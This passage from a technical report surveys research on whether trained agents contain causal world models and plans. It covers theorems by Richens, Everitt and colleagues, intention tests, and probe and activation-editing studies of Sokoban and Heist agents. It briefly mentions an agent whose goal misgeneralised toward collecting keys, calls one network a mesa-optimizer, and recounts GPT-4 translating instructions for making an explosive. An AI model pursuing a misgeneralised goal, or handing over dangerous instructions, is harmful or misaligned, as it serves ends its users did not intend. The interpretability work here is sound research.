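The experimenter can then change the environment through "local interventions". Each one replaces a variable's value with a new value that depends only on the old one, for instance by fixing it, shifting it by a constant or turning yes into no. The experimenter can also mix interventions, applying one with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The experimenter tells the agent which change has occurred, and the agent has to choose well without further training. This is easier than having to discover the change itself,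 so the agent would need at least the same knowledge in the harder case.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally under all such mixtures, its choices determine the arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff, directly or indirectly. The theorem assumes that no single policy is best in every version of the environment. It covers "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on exact numerical coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

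The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an agent must guess whether an unseen door is locked. It earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and guessing has no effect on the door. A caretaker leaves the door locked with probability 0.8 at night and 0.3 by day. The experimenter knows neither probability and observes only the guesses.

The experimenter announces that with probability q it will be night and nobody will touch the door, and that otherwise the experimenter will unlock it. An untouched door is locked at night with probability 0.8, so the overall probability that it is locked is 0.8q. An optimal agent guesses "locked" once this exceeds 0.5, which happens when q rises above 0.625. The experimenter varies q to find this switching point, then calculates the probability that an untouched door is locked at night as 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8.

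To find the daytime figure, the experimenter makes it day with probability q and otherwise locks the door. The door is then locked with probability 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q. The agent switches its guess at q = 0.714, which gives a daytime figure of 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.714 = 0.3. The night and day figures differ, and the experimenter set the time of day, so the agent's guesses reflect an effect of the time of day on the lock, not just a correlation between them.

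Real agents aren't optimal. If the agent's regret (its average shortfall from the best policy) can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the estimate for the night may be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. With regret of at most 0.01, the estimate falls between 0.79 and 0.81. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows in proportion to the regret as long as the regret is small. Higher regret may also make weak causal links undetectable. They also prove the converse, that anyone who has a causal model with small errors can work out policies with small regret.

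### Why the key task falls outside the theorem

In the example, guessing had no effect on the door. This fits the theorem's assumption that the agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that in turn affects the reward. Classification and prediction tasks usually meet this condition, but the key-and-door task doesn't, because taking the key changes what the door will do, and the door affects whether the agent gets the reward. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such tasks because the assumption mostly simplifies the proofs, but the 2024 paper doesn't prove that they do.

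One can redescribe the key task so that the theorem applies, but doing so has a drawback. Suppose the reward is 1, each step subtracts 0.01, the route via the key takes 20 steps and the direct route takes 10. Let the agent make a single decision, to fetch the key or go straight, and count everything that follows as part of the payoff. Fetching the key yields 0.80. Going straight yields 0.90 if the door is open and −0.10 if it is locked. The theorem now applies because the decision no longer influences any variable on the way to the payoff. If the door is locked with probability p, an optimal agent fetches the key when 0.80 > 0.90 − p, or p > 0.1.

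But the experimenter must know the payoff function to work backwards from the agent's choices, and that function now includes the fact that a locked door needs a key. The experimenter could infer how often the door is locked and what causes it to be locked, but would learn nothing new about what the key does, which the test was meant to find out.

The theorem also assumes that the agent does well under every mixture of changes to every relevant variable, whereas key experiments change only a few variables in a few ways. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

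Their result also implies that if the training data fit several causal structures, an agent can't learn the right one from the data alone. Nothing then guarantees that it will cope with changes whose effects depend on which structure is right. This applies to an agent trained only with locked doors, however well it can plan.

### Asking the agent to choose between goals

A later theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does cover tasks where actions change the environment. It concerns an agent that receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "get the key, then open the door, then return to the start", and its depth n is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include several sequences, in which case the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

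For every such goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate relative to an ideal agent. An agent with δ = 0.2 therefore succeeds at least 80% as often as an ideal agent.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

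|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The queries are either-or choices. For example, suppose a lock opens for the key 70% of the time and the door locks again after each attempt. The experimenter gives the agent the goal of either turning left and then getting at most k openings in 10 attempts, or turning right and then getting more than k. The first turn serves only to commit the agent to one of the two alternatives, so the experimenter can see its choice without waiting for the 10 attempts.

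The number of openings follows a binomial distribution, which gives the chance of success for each alternative.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Right |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Right |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Left |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left at k = 7, and the experimenter estimates the lock's probability as 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, because an optimal agent would switch at the same point for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range.

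A fairly unreliable agent can also give the same estimate. With δ = 0.2, the agent may choose the worse alternative only if it offers at least 80% of the better one's chance. The ratio is 0.350 ÷ 0.650 = 0.54 at k = 6 and 0.383 ÷ 0.617 = 0.62 at k = 7. Both are below 0.8, so this agent must switch at the same point as the optimal one.

In general, N attempts require a goal of depth 2N + 1. For the 70% lock the theorem guarantees the following maximum errors.

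| Attempts | Depth of goal | δ = 0 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.162 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.046 |

The guarantee is therefore the same for an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 100 attempts as for one that achieves the best possible rate on goals with 10 attempts. Even modest competence on long goals requires a lot of information about the lock.

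Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumption, because at every goal depth they failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, at roughly the rate the theorem gives for competent agents. So the procedure can work even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it, at least in a small environment where the researchers know the right answers.

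### Agents with one goal or a short horizon

Most agents in key experiments have only one goal, collecting the reward. Experimenters cannot give them another, such as opening a lock at most seven times, because their networks have no input for specifying one. An observer can learn little about the lock from how the agents behave under that one goal. If the reward is behind a locked door and there is nothing else to collect, fetching the key is the best policy whether the lock opens on 20% or 90% of attempts, provided that the agent can keep trying and the penalty per step is small. Two agents trained with these locks could therefore behave identically.

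Offering the agent an alternative, such as the second gem described earlier, partly solves this problem. If the agent must choose between a nearby gem worth g and one try at a lock with a reward of 1 behind it, it should prefer the gem once g exceeds the probability that the lock will open, ignoring the steps each option takes. An agent that switches at g = 0.7 behaves as if that probability were 0.7. The experimenter would still learn about only this one lock, and only if the agent had learned to weigh gems of different values.

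Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can extract any information about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome. The result applies to an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after the next action", and it holds because the same policy can be optimal for every possible value of a given probability. For example, when the agent is at the door with the key, trying the lock is the best way to have the door open at the next step whether the lock works one time in ten or nine times in ten. Such an agent would have no reason to fetch a distant key, because the key has no immediate effect on the door.

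An ordinary key room also fails to meet other conditions of the theorem. Every state must be reachable from every other, so there has to be some way to lock the door again and put the key back. The agent must see the complete state, but the agent in *Door Key* sees only seven by seven cells. The agent's policy must be deterministic, but many trained agents sample their actions from a probability distribution. An experimenter could build a suitable room and have the agent always take its most probable action, but Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn when it can't see everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this line of work with theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

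Even an agent that meets all of these conditions may lack some causal knowledge. Suppose a lamp above the door lights up whenever the lock opens. An agent can be competent at every goal if it knows that the lamp and lock change together when it turns the key. It needn't know whether the lock switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit releases the lock. But if someone removes the bulb, the key still works in the first case and fails in the second. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changed environments therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals in the same environment.

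### Containing a model and planning with it

Neither theorem rules out a lookup table. A table with the right response to every either-or goal would meet the competence condition, and the experimenter could extract the figure of 0.7 from it just as easily. The information is spread over the entries for different values of k, but the experimenter does the calculation, and the table never predicts anything. In the same way, someone could work out the length of the lunar cycle from a printed list of high tides.

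Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they state that they do not claim the agent uses it to plan.

A better argument against a table is the storage it would need. In an environment with 20 states, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible sequences of ten states to visit. A network of ordinary size that handles arbitrary sequences can't have a separate entry for each. But it might store just one route to each state and pursue the subgoals one after another, which requires very little planning. Either-or goals are harder to handle this way, because the agent has to commit to one alternative before it knows how the attempts will turn out. If an agent chose well between many alternatives unlike those in its training, it would be hard to explain how without some computation that compares their chances of success. This makes such a computation plausible, but no theorem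 proves that the agent must have one.

The extracted figure also describes the lock, and the agent need not "believe" it in any sense. Suppose an agent plans perfectly but on the false premise that the lock opens half the time. It would switch at k = 5, aiming for at most 5 openings. With the real lock, that succeeds 15% of the time, while the alternative would have succeeded 85% of the time. The agent's δ is therefore at least 0.82, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about it at this depth. Richens and colleagues note that one can instead assume the agent is competent by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, and would return 0.5. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't serve as evidence of one.

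### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Both theorems assume an agent that does well in a huge range of conditions. More often, experimenters have observed an agent in a few conditions and want to predict what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much experimenters can infer in this situation. They made the generous assumptions that the agent behaves as if it maximised its expected payoff according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

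Even then, several models can fit the same behaviour. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. They construct two models that agree on every probability an observer could measure in training. The models differ once every patient takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Under one model, treatment 1 then helps 80% of patients and treatment 0 helps 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 helps 40% and treatment 0 helps 80%. An observer who doesn't know which model describes the system can't predict which treatment it will choose.

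Sometimes an observer can rule out a choice, and Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when. Let z be the condition that the experimenter is going to impose. If success is all or nothing and the agent's choice has no influence on z, then in the simplest case the agent will certainly prefer choice d to choice d* only if

P_d(success and z) > P_d*(success and z) + 1 − P(z),

where all the probabilities come from the training environment.

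Each room has a red key, a blue key and a lamp. Whenever the lamp was on in training, the red key opened the door and the blue key did not. The experimenter now switches the lamp on in every room. If it was on in 60% of training rooms, the agent expects the red key to work in at least those 60%. The observer can't tell from the agent's behaviour in the other 40% what it expects there with the lamp on. At worst, it expects only the blue key to work in all of them. The red key is still ahead by 0.6 to 0.4, so the observer can rule out the blue key. If the lamp was on in only 40% of training rooms, the worst case favours the blue key by 0.6 to 0.4, and the observer can't rule out either key.

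For an agent that never met an open door in training, P(z) is zero when z is "the door starts open", so the left side of the inequality is 0 and the right side is 1. We therefore can't infer from the agent's behaviour in training whether it would fetch the key or leave it in that case, even if the agent is a planner with a perfect model of the rooms it knows.

Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, an observer cannot rule out any choice it might make, however much of its earlier behaviour they have seen. Information about the new environment can make some predictions possible again, which is a good reason to show the agent exactly what has changed, as the demonstration at the door does in a revaluation test.

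The calculation also depends on knowing the agent's objective. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent whose objective only correlates with the measured payoff. An observer who knows how strong the correlation is may still be able to make some weaker predictions, but one who knows nothing about it can make none. A key-seeker is an extreme case, because predictions based on the reward would fail once collecting keys no longer earned reward.

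*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites these limits to support a broader claim, that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It adds that an agent may miss its goal in a gridworld while acting sensibly on false information about the grid. The broader claim needs that kind of additional argument because the theorems concern only which choices an observer can predict in new conditions, and an experimenter could still run the agent in those conditions.

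### Fetching the key in order to open the door

Running the agent in new conditions can help identify why it fetches the key. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that directly suggests an experiment. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would have no reason to do so if the plants were going to grow anyway.

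By this definition, an agent fetches the key in order to open the door only if a guaranteed open door would remove its reason to fetch the key. In the formal version, π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ is an alternative policy and Y is a set of outcomes. The outcomes in Y are intended if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and if no smaller set of outcomes would do. U is the agent's own payoff, calculated with the agent's own model of the world. The requirement that Y be as small as possible keeps out side effects. An agent that fetches the key may also leave an empty cell behind, but guaranteeing an empty cell would not make it any more attractive to go straight to a locked door.

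With the payoffs used above, a planner earns 0.80 by fetching the key and −0.10 by going straight to the locked door. If the door were guaranteed to open, going straight would earn 0.90, so the planner would no longer fetch the key. It therefore intends to open the door when it fetches the key. It also intends to have the key, because with a key already in hand it could go straight to the door and earn about 0.90. This agrees with ordinary usage, where someone who intends an end also intends the means. In rooms where the door starts open, fetching the key doesn't cause the door to be open, so an agent that picks up a key there can't be doing so in order to open the door.

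A key-seeker, by contrast, intends to have the key but not to open the door. Suppose it values having a key at 0.50, places no value on the reward and loses 0.01 per step. The 20-step route via the key is worth 0.30 to it, and going straight is worth −0.10. A guaranteed open door would not change the value of going straight, but already having a key would raise it to 0.40, making it better than the route via the key. An experimenter can distinguish the two agents by opening the door in one set of rooms and giving the agent a key at the start in another.

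Agents with mixed motives are harder for the definition to handle. Suppose an agent values the reward at 1 and having a key at 0.20. Fetching the key is worth 1.00 to it, and going straight through an open door only 0.90, so it fetches the key even when the door is open. If it had the key from the start, the direct route would be better, at 1.10. When the only alternatives compared are routes that skip the key, this agent counts under the definition as intending to have the key but not to open the door. Yet it would have fetched the key to open the door even if it hadn't liked keys at all, so a strong enough liking for keys can hide an agent's other reason for fetching one.

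Experimenters usually can't observe an agent's utilities or its model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if its policy changes when experimenters fix that outcome in advance. They prove that this agrees with their original definition if the agent adopts the best policy under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. The cautious planner described earlier does not meet this condition. It would fetch the key in order to open the door, but it would fail the behavioural test because, having never seen an open door, it would still fetch the key if the door were fixed open.

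Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to CoinRun. The agent that had learned to run right kept going to the end of the level even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route in the same situation, so getting the coin counts as intended.

An agent that follows a conditional rule can pass this test. It skips the key when the door is open, so by the behavioural definition it fetches the key in order to open the door. By the same definition, a thermostat intends to warm the room, since it switches the heating off if someone else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may ascribe intention to anything that adapts under intervention, and they consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble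 rational agents. Although a trained network with frozen parameters is strictly a single, unchanging policy, they apply the definition to such networks by comparing what the agents do.

This is difficult partly because opening the door in advance both guarantees the outcome and changes what the agent sees. Ward and colleagues report a case where a similar problem leads to the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make the explosive. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 refused because the added sentence revealed what the text was about.

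In a key room, the experimenter can disable the lock but leave the door looking closed, as in the revaluation test described earlier, so that the door is guaranteed to open without the key but looks the same. An agent that responds only to the door's appearance still fetches the key, and so shows no intention to open the door. A planner that has learned from the demonstration goes straight to the door. As with the swapped keys, an agent trained on many similar rooms could also pass by following a longer rule. To tell it from a planner, experimenters would have to vary the demonstration further or examine the network's internal activity.

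## Looking for a plan inside the network

A neural network computes each action from its activations, the numbers its units produce for the current input. In a simulation, an experimenter can record all of these numbers and overwrite any of them, which is not possible with a rook's brain. If an agent represents "get the key, then go through the door" before it moves, its activations should contain some trace of that plan. Researchers have found such traces in networks that play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, and have changed the agent's behavior by altering them. Studies of agents that use keys have not got as far.

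### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read a stated piece of information from a network's activations. Only the probe learns, while the network stays as it is. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

l_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights of the same length. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. To find out whether an agent's network registers that it has the key, the experimenter would record g at many steps, label each step "key" or "no key", train the probe on some episodes and test it on others.

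A probe that accurately reports whether the agent has the key may be reading something else. In the corridor from *Breaking Habits*, the agent always has the key from cell 3 onwards, so a probe could label those steps perfectly from the agent's position alone. The experimenter would have to test it on steps where position gives the wrong answer, for instance with the agent in cell 6 without the key. A probe with many weights might also compute the answer itself from a copy of the observation inside the network. To check for this, experimenters train the same kind of probe on the raw observation and compare the results.

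The network may also contain the information without using it, so experimenters test for use by intervening on the activations. The simplest way is to replace g with g + w_k, which pushes the activations towards answer k, and see whether the agent then behaves as expected for k. This is do(X = x) applied inside the network. An agent is planning only if its plans influence what it does, and a probe alone can't show that they do.

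Probes that predict an agent's future are easy to over-interpret. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96-cell arena where they had to find food and water and avoid predators. Linear probes could decode an agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance, up to 50–100 steps into the past or future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard this as a sign of implicit planning. However, the agents were also trained to predict their own current position, and without that objective the probes did no better than chance. If an agent encodes its current position and tends to repeat the same routes, a probe can predict roughly where it will be later, even if the agent has not planned to go there. The main results don't include an experiment that changes the decoded future position and checks whether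 the agent then goes somewhere else.

### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this game by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. Their best general design has three layers, each arranged as a grid that matches the board. The network runs through the layers three times before each move (each pass is a "tick") and carries its activations over to the next step. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

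Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to cope with new puzzles, to learn from relatively little data, and to do better with more time to compute. They tested the last of these by making trained agents stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of each level. The board stayed the same while the network kept computing. Performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, but a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

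A fixed routine would not benefit from the extra ticks. But they could help any computation that settles gradually, including a set of learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues later pointed out that the behaviour might come from a mechanism other than planning.

Guez and colleagues also trained agents on Boxworld, which is closer to the key room. Coloured keys open boxes of the same colour, each key works once, and opening the wrong box can leave the agent stuck. But the researchers who later looked inside these networks concentrated on Sokoban.

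### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the experimenters could label a board only after the episode ended.

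Each probe predicted the answer for a square from just the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer, so it had only 5 × 32 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the activations from the eight neighbouring positions hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores information about a square at that square's position.

When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows over the whole board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. The routes develop over several ticks, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In some examples, the arrows first trace a direct route that is blocked, and a longer route then replaces it. In others, two boxes exchange targets. Bush and colleagues picked these examples by hand, but they also measured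 the change over 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to stand still for five steps. The arrows matched the agent's eventual moves more and more closely over those 15 extra ticks.

The experimenters then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent used the short route. The experimenters added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random vectors of similar size.

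| Layer | Agent takes the long route | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded in about 30% of levels in five of the six conditions, and the rate varied widely from one set of vectors to another. With only two routes available, anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent along the other. The box results for layer 3 are therefore the most convincing, because random vectors there almost never produced the long route, while the probe's vectors produced it four times out of five. The 200 levels of each type consist of 25 designs in eight orientations, so they are less varied than the number suggests.

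The plan representations appeared at about the same stage of training as the benefit from extra thinking time. This timing is weak evidence on its own, because many abilities improve together during training, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

### Readable information that hardly matters

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a network of the same design. They used difficult levels from a standard collection instead of handmade ones, and about 24,000 test cases. They also edited the activations more carefully, making the smallest change that raises a probe's score to a chosen level α:

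h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) ÷ |p|².

Here h is the original list of activations, p is the probe's weights and |p|² is the sum of their squares. If the score is already above α, the activations stay the same.

The table shows how well each probe reads its information and how often an edit changed behaviour as intended. The F1 score combines the share of true cases that a probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and 100 is perfect.

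| Information | F1 score of the probe | Edit changed behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's own moves, but editing the next box almost never had the intended effect. An experimenter with only the F1 scores might have concluded that the agent first chooses a box and then finds a route for it.

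The 7.1% seems to contradict the result of Bush and colleagues, who redirected the agent's walk in over 90% of their levels. Two differences between the experiments probably explain the gap. Bush and colleagues edited the whole short route at every step, whereas the 2024 study edited only the square where the agent or box was at the time and left the rest of the plan in place. Their levels also had the agent walk some distance before it reached any boxes, which probably matters because later work from 2025 found that the representation of the agent's own path affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box.

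Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent seemed to resist edits that would push a box into a hopeless position, so they also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. By this measure, the success rate for box pushes rose from 49.3% to 82.5%. But at least one of three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance, would succeed 87% of the time, so the higher rate isn't evidence of resistance. Once the experimenters stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

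The 2024 study also helps explain why thinking time helps the agent. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first few steps of a level. When it began a circle, its decoded plans were worse than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 score of 51 against 68), but they improved faster while it circled (by 0.96 points per step against 0.60). Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, so it had apparently learned to circle to get more time to plan. An experimenter who counted wasted steps in a key room would mark the agent down for this circling.

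### How the network builds the plan

A probe can show that a plan exists, but not how the network arrives at it. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for each square of the board. They found that 59 of the 96 channels carry future moves, and named these path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box there will go right, and researchers can read this without a probe. Some channels hold moves that are coming soon and others hold later ones, so the network can keep plans for two boxes that have to cross the same square at different times.

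To test whether the agent depends on these channels, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute it from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the 37 other channels instead. The first test erased more channels, which could explain part of the difference, so the researchers also erased 37 path channels chosen at random. The share still fell by 41.3%.

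The weights that connect the channels extend the plan. If a square is active in the "box right" channel, one set of weights activates the next square to the right, and a mirror-image set extends routes backwards from the targets. Other weights connect channels for different directions and allow turns. These are weaker, so a route continues straight where it can. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a route from growing into them. The same weights can carry the negative values back along the route and erase it, so that an alternative can form.

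Together, these weights encode that pushing right moves a box one square to the right unless something is in the way. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model, meaning information about which state follows from which action. In this report's terms, they are part of a causal model of the task. That part covers movement and obstacles. Sokoban has no object that, like a key, changes what another object does.

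When two routes for the same box are active, channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes part, until only one route remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. They studied one network in detail and found the same components in four others.

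Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. For the agent's own path, direct editing worked in 53.2% of cases and the probe in 20.7%. The researchers conclude that the probes put some weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but those channels come just before the network's output, so an edit there changes the move without changing any plan. A higher success rate is therefore not always better evidence of a plan.

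### Whether this counts as search

The researchers who studied these networks disagree about whether to call the process search. Bush and colleagues say it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. The 2024 study defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. It reported, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. The researchers had failed to decode a value for each plan, and the number of thinking steps a level needed did not track the number of positions a standard search program had to examine.

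A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues found competing routes inside the network and a mechanism that selects between them. They now described the network as a mesa-optimizer, the term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for a trained network that is itself an optimizer.

Whether the network evaluates its plans remains in dispute. In some ways an activation in a path channel behaves like an estimate of value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the agent takes the route with the stronger activations. But these activations don't reflect a route's length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The agent still tends to take shorter routes because the network finishes building them first. If a route grows by one square per tick from each end, a 6-square route is complete after 3 ticks and a 12-square route after 6, by which time the shorter one may already have suppressed the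 longer one. The agent therefore gets most of the benefit of comparing lengths without comparing them. The researchers used this dependence on timing to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

This network checks whether a route can connect a box to a target and drops the routes that can't, but it probably doesn't score whole plans against an objective. Whether it does search therefore depends on whether search requires that scoring. The definition of planning used here requires only that the agent evaluate plans by predicting their consequences, and dropping a route because it runs into a wall seems to meet it.

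The result may depend on the network's layers having the same layout as the board, which makes it easy to store a plan as arrows on squares. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a similar network playing a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment can learn to plan.

### Redirecting the Heist agent

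The small network trained on Heist did use keys. In the cross-shaped maze without locks, it nearly always went to the blue key first. Researchers also edited its activations in this maze. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went to the green key in 94% of runs. When they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key in 52%. The edits changed the agent's destination, but it could still navigate the maze in most runs.

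The researchers traced the effect to negative activations that mark the parts of the maze the agent hasn't visited. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that place rise towards zero. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the episode, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This fits the earlier conclusion that the agent follows a fixed order. The researchers aren't sure why subtracting a constant sent the agent to the red key.

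In another experiment, the researchers set the activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze. The agent could still walk anywhere, but in 100% of runs it avoided those regions and went to an object elsewhere. When the objects were moved to different arms, the agent kept avoiding the zeroed regions, whatever they now contained.

The researchers caution that some of their interventions push the network outside its normal range. Most of the successful edits to single channels needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of ordinary activations. An agent might respond to such values, and perhaps to the added constant, through a pathway that it doesn't use in its usual choices. The zeroing experiment is stronger evidence because the network often produces zeros in normal play.

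Probes on this network identified the agent's next target object with up to 99.3% accuracy. The edits changed which object the agent went for, or which part of the maze it avoided, but they were tested in a maze with no locks. These results therefore don't show whether the network connects the green key with the green lock.

### Maps and plans in a language model

GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that sometimes picked up useless keys, wrote out some reasoning before each move. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also reports how well probes could classify each cell from the model's activations just before this reasoning began. The possible labels were agent, goal, wall, open floor and outside the grid. A linear probe was right for 39.1% of cells, and a probe with a hidden layer for about 70%. The resulting maps usually marked the right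 cells as agent and goal, but also gave those labels to several neighbouring cells.

The researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map, compared them with the model's moves, and found an average agreement of 84%. According to the paper, this is the share of moves that were optimal on both the real grid and the decoded one. That can't be quite right, because in one group of grids the agreement was 93.7% although only 88.9% of moves were optimal on the real grid. The figure may instead be the share of correct moves that were also optimal on the decoded map. If so, it is weak evidence that the model acts on the map, since many of the same moves will be optimal on the real grid and on a roughly accurate map of it, whether or not the model uses the map.

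The model's mistakes are more informative. Depending on grid size, 42% to 74% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. So the model may often have represented the grid incorrectly and then chosen a move that suited that representation. But the paper again doesn't report how often this would happen by chance, and even a random mistake could easily be correct on a map with the agent or the goal slightly out of place.

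The researchers also trained a larger decoder to read the model's next ten moves at once. Before the reasoning, it got the first move right in 40.3% of cases and the first four in 13%. After the reasoning, the figures were 53.9% and 9%. The paper compares these with random guessing among four directions, which would give 25% and 0.4%. Guessing between only the two directions that lead towards the goal would give about 50% and 6%. The decoder therefore read little more than a general heading, plus perhaps some information about the next few moves.

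The researchers leave causal links between these representations and the model's behaviour to future work, so the evidence so far is correlational. The map probes also had no label for keys or doors, so they can't help explain why the model went after keys it didn't need.

### The missing test of what the key does

A limited search found no study that located and altered a network's representation of what a key does. The Heist experiments changed the agent's target and the regions it avoided, and the Sokoban experiments changed the agent's route. Either kind of edit could send an agent to another key without affecting any information about which key opens the door.

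A probe can learn to read a fact only if that fact varies between examples. If the red key opens the door in every room, every example has the same label and the probe has nothing to learn from. In the room that Déletang and colleagues used, a probe could learn to read the state of the door, which varies, but not what the key does, because that never changes.

The experimenter would therefore need rooms that differ in what each key opens. Suppose each room has a red key, a blue key, a locked door and a locked chest. In half the rooms, the red key opens the door and the blue key opens the chest. In the other half, the reverse is true. Each episode begins with a demonstration of which key opens what. The experimenter then puts everything back, so both kinds of room look the same and only the agent's memory can contain information about which key opens the door.

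If the key that opens the door is always the key the agent is about to fetch, a probe meant to detect the first could read the second instead. To prevent this, the reward can be behind the door in half the rooms and in the chest in the other half. The agent then needs the red key when that key opens whichever of the two holds the reward. Across all the rooms, knowing which key the agent is about to fetch doesn't help predict which one opens the door.

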